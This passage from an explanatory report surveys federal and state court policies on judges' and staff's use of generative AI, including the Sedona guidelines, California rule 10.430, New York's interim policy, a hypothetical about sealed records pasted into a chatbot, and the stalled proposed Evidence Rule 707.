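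Some judges turn to one another for guidance through the Judicial AI Consortium, which Rodriguez helped found and which had about 350 members by June 2026. It admits only judges, excludes vendors and holds an open forum about once a quarter. In October 2025 the federal task force was considering a website where courts could share their local rules and uses of AI, which would give judges outside the consortium some of the same help.

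### Access to approved tools

Several surveyed judges were in courts that still had no approved AI tools in December 2025, and a policy that permits only approved tools is of little use there. In one chambers, only the judge had official access, so the clerks had to do their research without AI or find their own tool.

Access to AI tools depends on the district because the guidance refers to "locally approved" tools and each of the 94 districts runs its own technology. Each may have to review the same product's security and contract terms separately. A large district can perhaps spare someone for this, but a small one may leave the AI features switched off. Katherine Forrest, a retired federal judge, told Law360 that many courts lack the money for vetted tools or dedicated IT staff.

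The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts says in its annual report for 2025 that Congress froze the judiciary's funding for the second year in a row. The courts were also replacing their electronic filing system after repeated cyberattacks, so the staff needed for a new AI tool had more urgent work to do.

New Jersey's state courts built their own tool on a commercial language model but kept it inside the judiciary's network, where only authenticated users can upload and query documents. Its use grew from 11 participants in early 2025 to more than 2,000 users in 2026. State court administrators can introduce such a tool in every court at once, which is much harder in the federal system. Rodriguez is working towards a tool for his own district that other federal courts could later adopt.

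More federal judges probably have an approved tool now than in December 2025, but nobody seems to have published a count of the districts or chambers with one.

### The Sedona guidelines

Judges who wanted more detail could turn to *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines that five judges and Maura Grossman, a computer science professor and lawyer, had published in February 2025. The judges include Rodriguez, Allison Goddard of San Diego and Scott Schlegel of Louisiana. The guidelines grew out of an American Bar Association working group and appeared in the journal of the Sedona Conference, a nonprofit legal research institute, but they reflect only the views of the six people who wrote them.

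The guidelines by Dixon and colleagues may have influenced the interim guidance, which Conrad described as "general, non-technical suggestions". Dixon and colleagues call their own text "general, non-technical advice". Their guidelines had reached court staff, because *AI & the Law* (2025), a newsletter for the federal courts, covered a webinar about them in March.

The guidelines are more specific than Conrad's letter. They list fourteen possible uses, from scheduling to unofficial translations. Judges may use AI for legal research if the tool draws on a comprehensive collection of reputable authorities. They may also use it to summarise exhibits, build timelines, proofread draft opinions and check whether the parties have misstated the law. The only orders listed for AI to draft are "routine administrative orders". Rodriguez goes beyond the list he helped write when he has AI draft a ruling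 on a contested motion, although the guidelines don't forbid all other uses.

Dixon and colleagues also raise a problem missing from Conrad's summary. A judge who asks AI about a case may receive information that the parties have had no chance to answer. In the supervisor's case, the judge might ask a chatbot whether warehouses commonly cut supervisors' jobs when they automate. If the answer is yes, the judge may find the company's explanation more believable. Neither side offered that information as evidence, and the supervisor's lawyer can't challenge it without knowing that the judge asked.

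### Binding rules in California and New York

California's court leaders went further and required every state court that did not ban generative AI to adopt a policy by 15 December 2025, while the Northwestern survey was still open. The Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025) include the full text of the rule, 10.430, and the reasons for it. An early draft applied only to courts that chose to permit AI. Judge Karnow of San Francisco pointed out that a court could avoid the rule by taking no position, so the drafters extended it to cover those courts. About a quarter of the judges in the federal survey likewise had no official policy either way.

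Each California court's policy must do the following, among other things:

- ban entering confidential or other nonpublic information into a public AI system
- require reasonable steps to verify AI material and correct its errors
- require reasonable steps to remove biased, offensive or harmful content
- require disclosure when a finished work for the public consists entirely of AI output.

The policy covers court staff for any purpose, but it covers judges only outside their "adjudicative role", a term the drafters chose not to define. A separate standard, 10.80, applies to judges when they decide cases. It contains similar points but uses "should" where the rule uses "must", and it recommends only that judges consider disclosure.

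Lamar Baker, a California appeals judge, objected that the standard was far too loose. He read it as allowing a judge to upload the briefs and record to a secure AI system, have it write the opinion, read the result and file it without telling the parties or even the other judges on the panel. The drafters replied that the state's code of judicial ethics already "likely" prohibits judges from having AI write their opinions, and they left further guidance to the state supreme court's ethics committees. That leaves considerable uncertainty about whether judges may have AI write their opinions, the use that worries people most.

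Six commenters wanted to ban AI from adjudicative work such as writing opinions and orders. The drafters thought a ban would be hard to write well. One proposal, to bar AI from any task that might affect the substance of a decision, would have ruled out trusted legal research tools and even some grammar checkers. The drafters also rejected a broad duty to disclose AI use, since readers might distrust an order merely because a staff attorney had done some research with AI. The duty they adopted is so narrow that a person who edits an AI draft may not have to disclose anything.

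The New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) announced an interim policy in October 2025 for judges and staff. They may use only generative AI tools on the court system's approved list, and must not use AI for decisions that a judge is ethically obliged to make. The policy covers court work on any device, including a personal phone.

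New York also requires initial and continuing AI training for all judges and for other employees with computer access. Yet in June 2026 Law360 reported that the National Center for State Courts knew of no state that specifically mandated such training for judges. The center had either overlooked New York or used a narrower definition. California's statewide rule does not require training, but courts in at least four counties do, including San Francisco and Santa Clara.

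### A sealed filing and a public chatbot

Suppose the warehouse company files the personnel records of several employees under seal because they describe medical leave. A law clerk is short of time and pastes them into the free version of a public chatbot, which may use what people type to train future models. The summary is accurate. The table shows how each set of rules would treat the upload:

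| Rules | May the clerk do this? | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal interim guidance | Probably not. It includes recommendations on confidentiality and data security, but Conrad's letter does not give their wording | Advice |
| Sedona guidelines | No, unless the clerk is reasonably confident that the tool will keep the records confidential | Advice |
| California rule 10.430 | No. Court policies must ban putting sealed material into a public AI system | Binding |
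| New York interim policy | No, unless the court system has approved the chatbot | Binding |

A federal clerk who pasted a sealed record into a chatbot would also break the ordinary duty of confidentiality. An AI rule is still useful because a clerk who would never email the record to a stranger may not think of pasting it into a chatbot as disclosure.

The rules differ more if the California judge pastes in the records while working on the ruling, because the advisory standard then applies instead of the binding rule. Under that standard, the judge "should not" do it, although other laws and the ethics code still apply. New York's policy, by contrast, covers the judge and the clerk in the same way.

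Suppose instead that the clerk uses a paid version whose contract forbids training on the court's data. Under the Sedona guidelines, that might give the clerk enough confidence to go ahead after reading the terms of service. California's definition of a public system depends on whether anyone outside the court can access the data or train AI on it. Read literally, that definition could include a paid product if the vendor's employees can open the uploads. In New York, the clerk only has to check whether the tool is on the approved list. That is the simplest test to apply, but it depends on the court system having examined the contract properly.

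Even if the records were not sealed, California would forbid putting some of their contents into a public system. Its list of personal information includes dates of birth, addresses and medical information, and the exhibits in an age discrimination case contain many dates of birth. A federal judge's chambers policy might not cover this, and a clerk whose judge "permits" AI could reasonably conclude that any document on the public docket is safe to upload.

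### Developments up to December 2026

Nothing permanent seems to have replaced the interim guidance. Sidney Thomas, the Ninth Circuit judge who leads the task force, gave an update in September 2026 after a meeting of the Judicial Conference, the body that makes policy for the federal courts. According to InternetUA's summary of the Reuters report, the task force has 24 members and has identified more than 60 issues, including information security, ethics training, probation and the work of public defenders. It has prepared 30 recommendations, including the July 2025 guidance.

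Thomas expected further recommendations within a year, which would then go to the Judicial Conference. Federal judges may therefore be working from the temporary guidance well into 2027. The Conference's *Judicial Conference News Releases* does not include an announcement of the September session, but that list is selective. Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight* lists the misuse of AI among the hottest topics at what appears to be the same meeting.

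The U.S. Senate's *Research and Oversight of AI in Courts Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in March 2026, would create a 15-member task force to study speech-to-text software for court transcripts, including whether it alters the words of people with accents or speech impediments. The eleven members from outside the federal government could not work for AI companies. Despite its title, the bill does not direct the task force to study judges' use of AI, such as chatbots, legal research tools or AI drafts of rulings.

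The federal courts' main attempt at a binding rule on AI concerns the evidence that parties present at trial rather than judges' own use of AI. *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the same reliability standard as an expert's testimony. If the warehouse company offered an AI analysis of its dismissals as evidence that age played no part, it would have to show that the method was reliable. The rule would not apply if the judge read an AI summary of the same records in chambers.

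That proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). In May 2026 it decided not to advance the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not have taken effect for more than three years after that. Overley's *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (2026) reported that the committee was planning a symposium and studying a survey of nearly 1,000 judges about AI. That is almost nine times as many judges as answered the Northwestern survey.

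By the autumn, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The obstacles included the burden on trial lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement over how to define AI.
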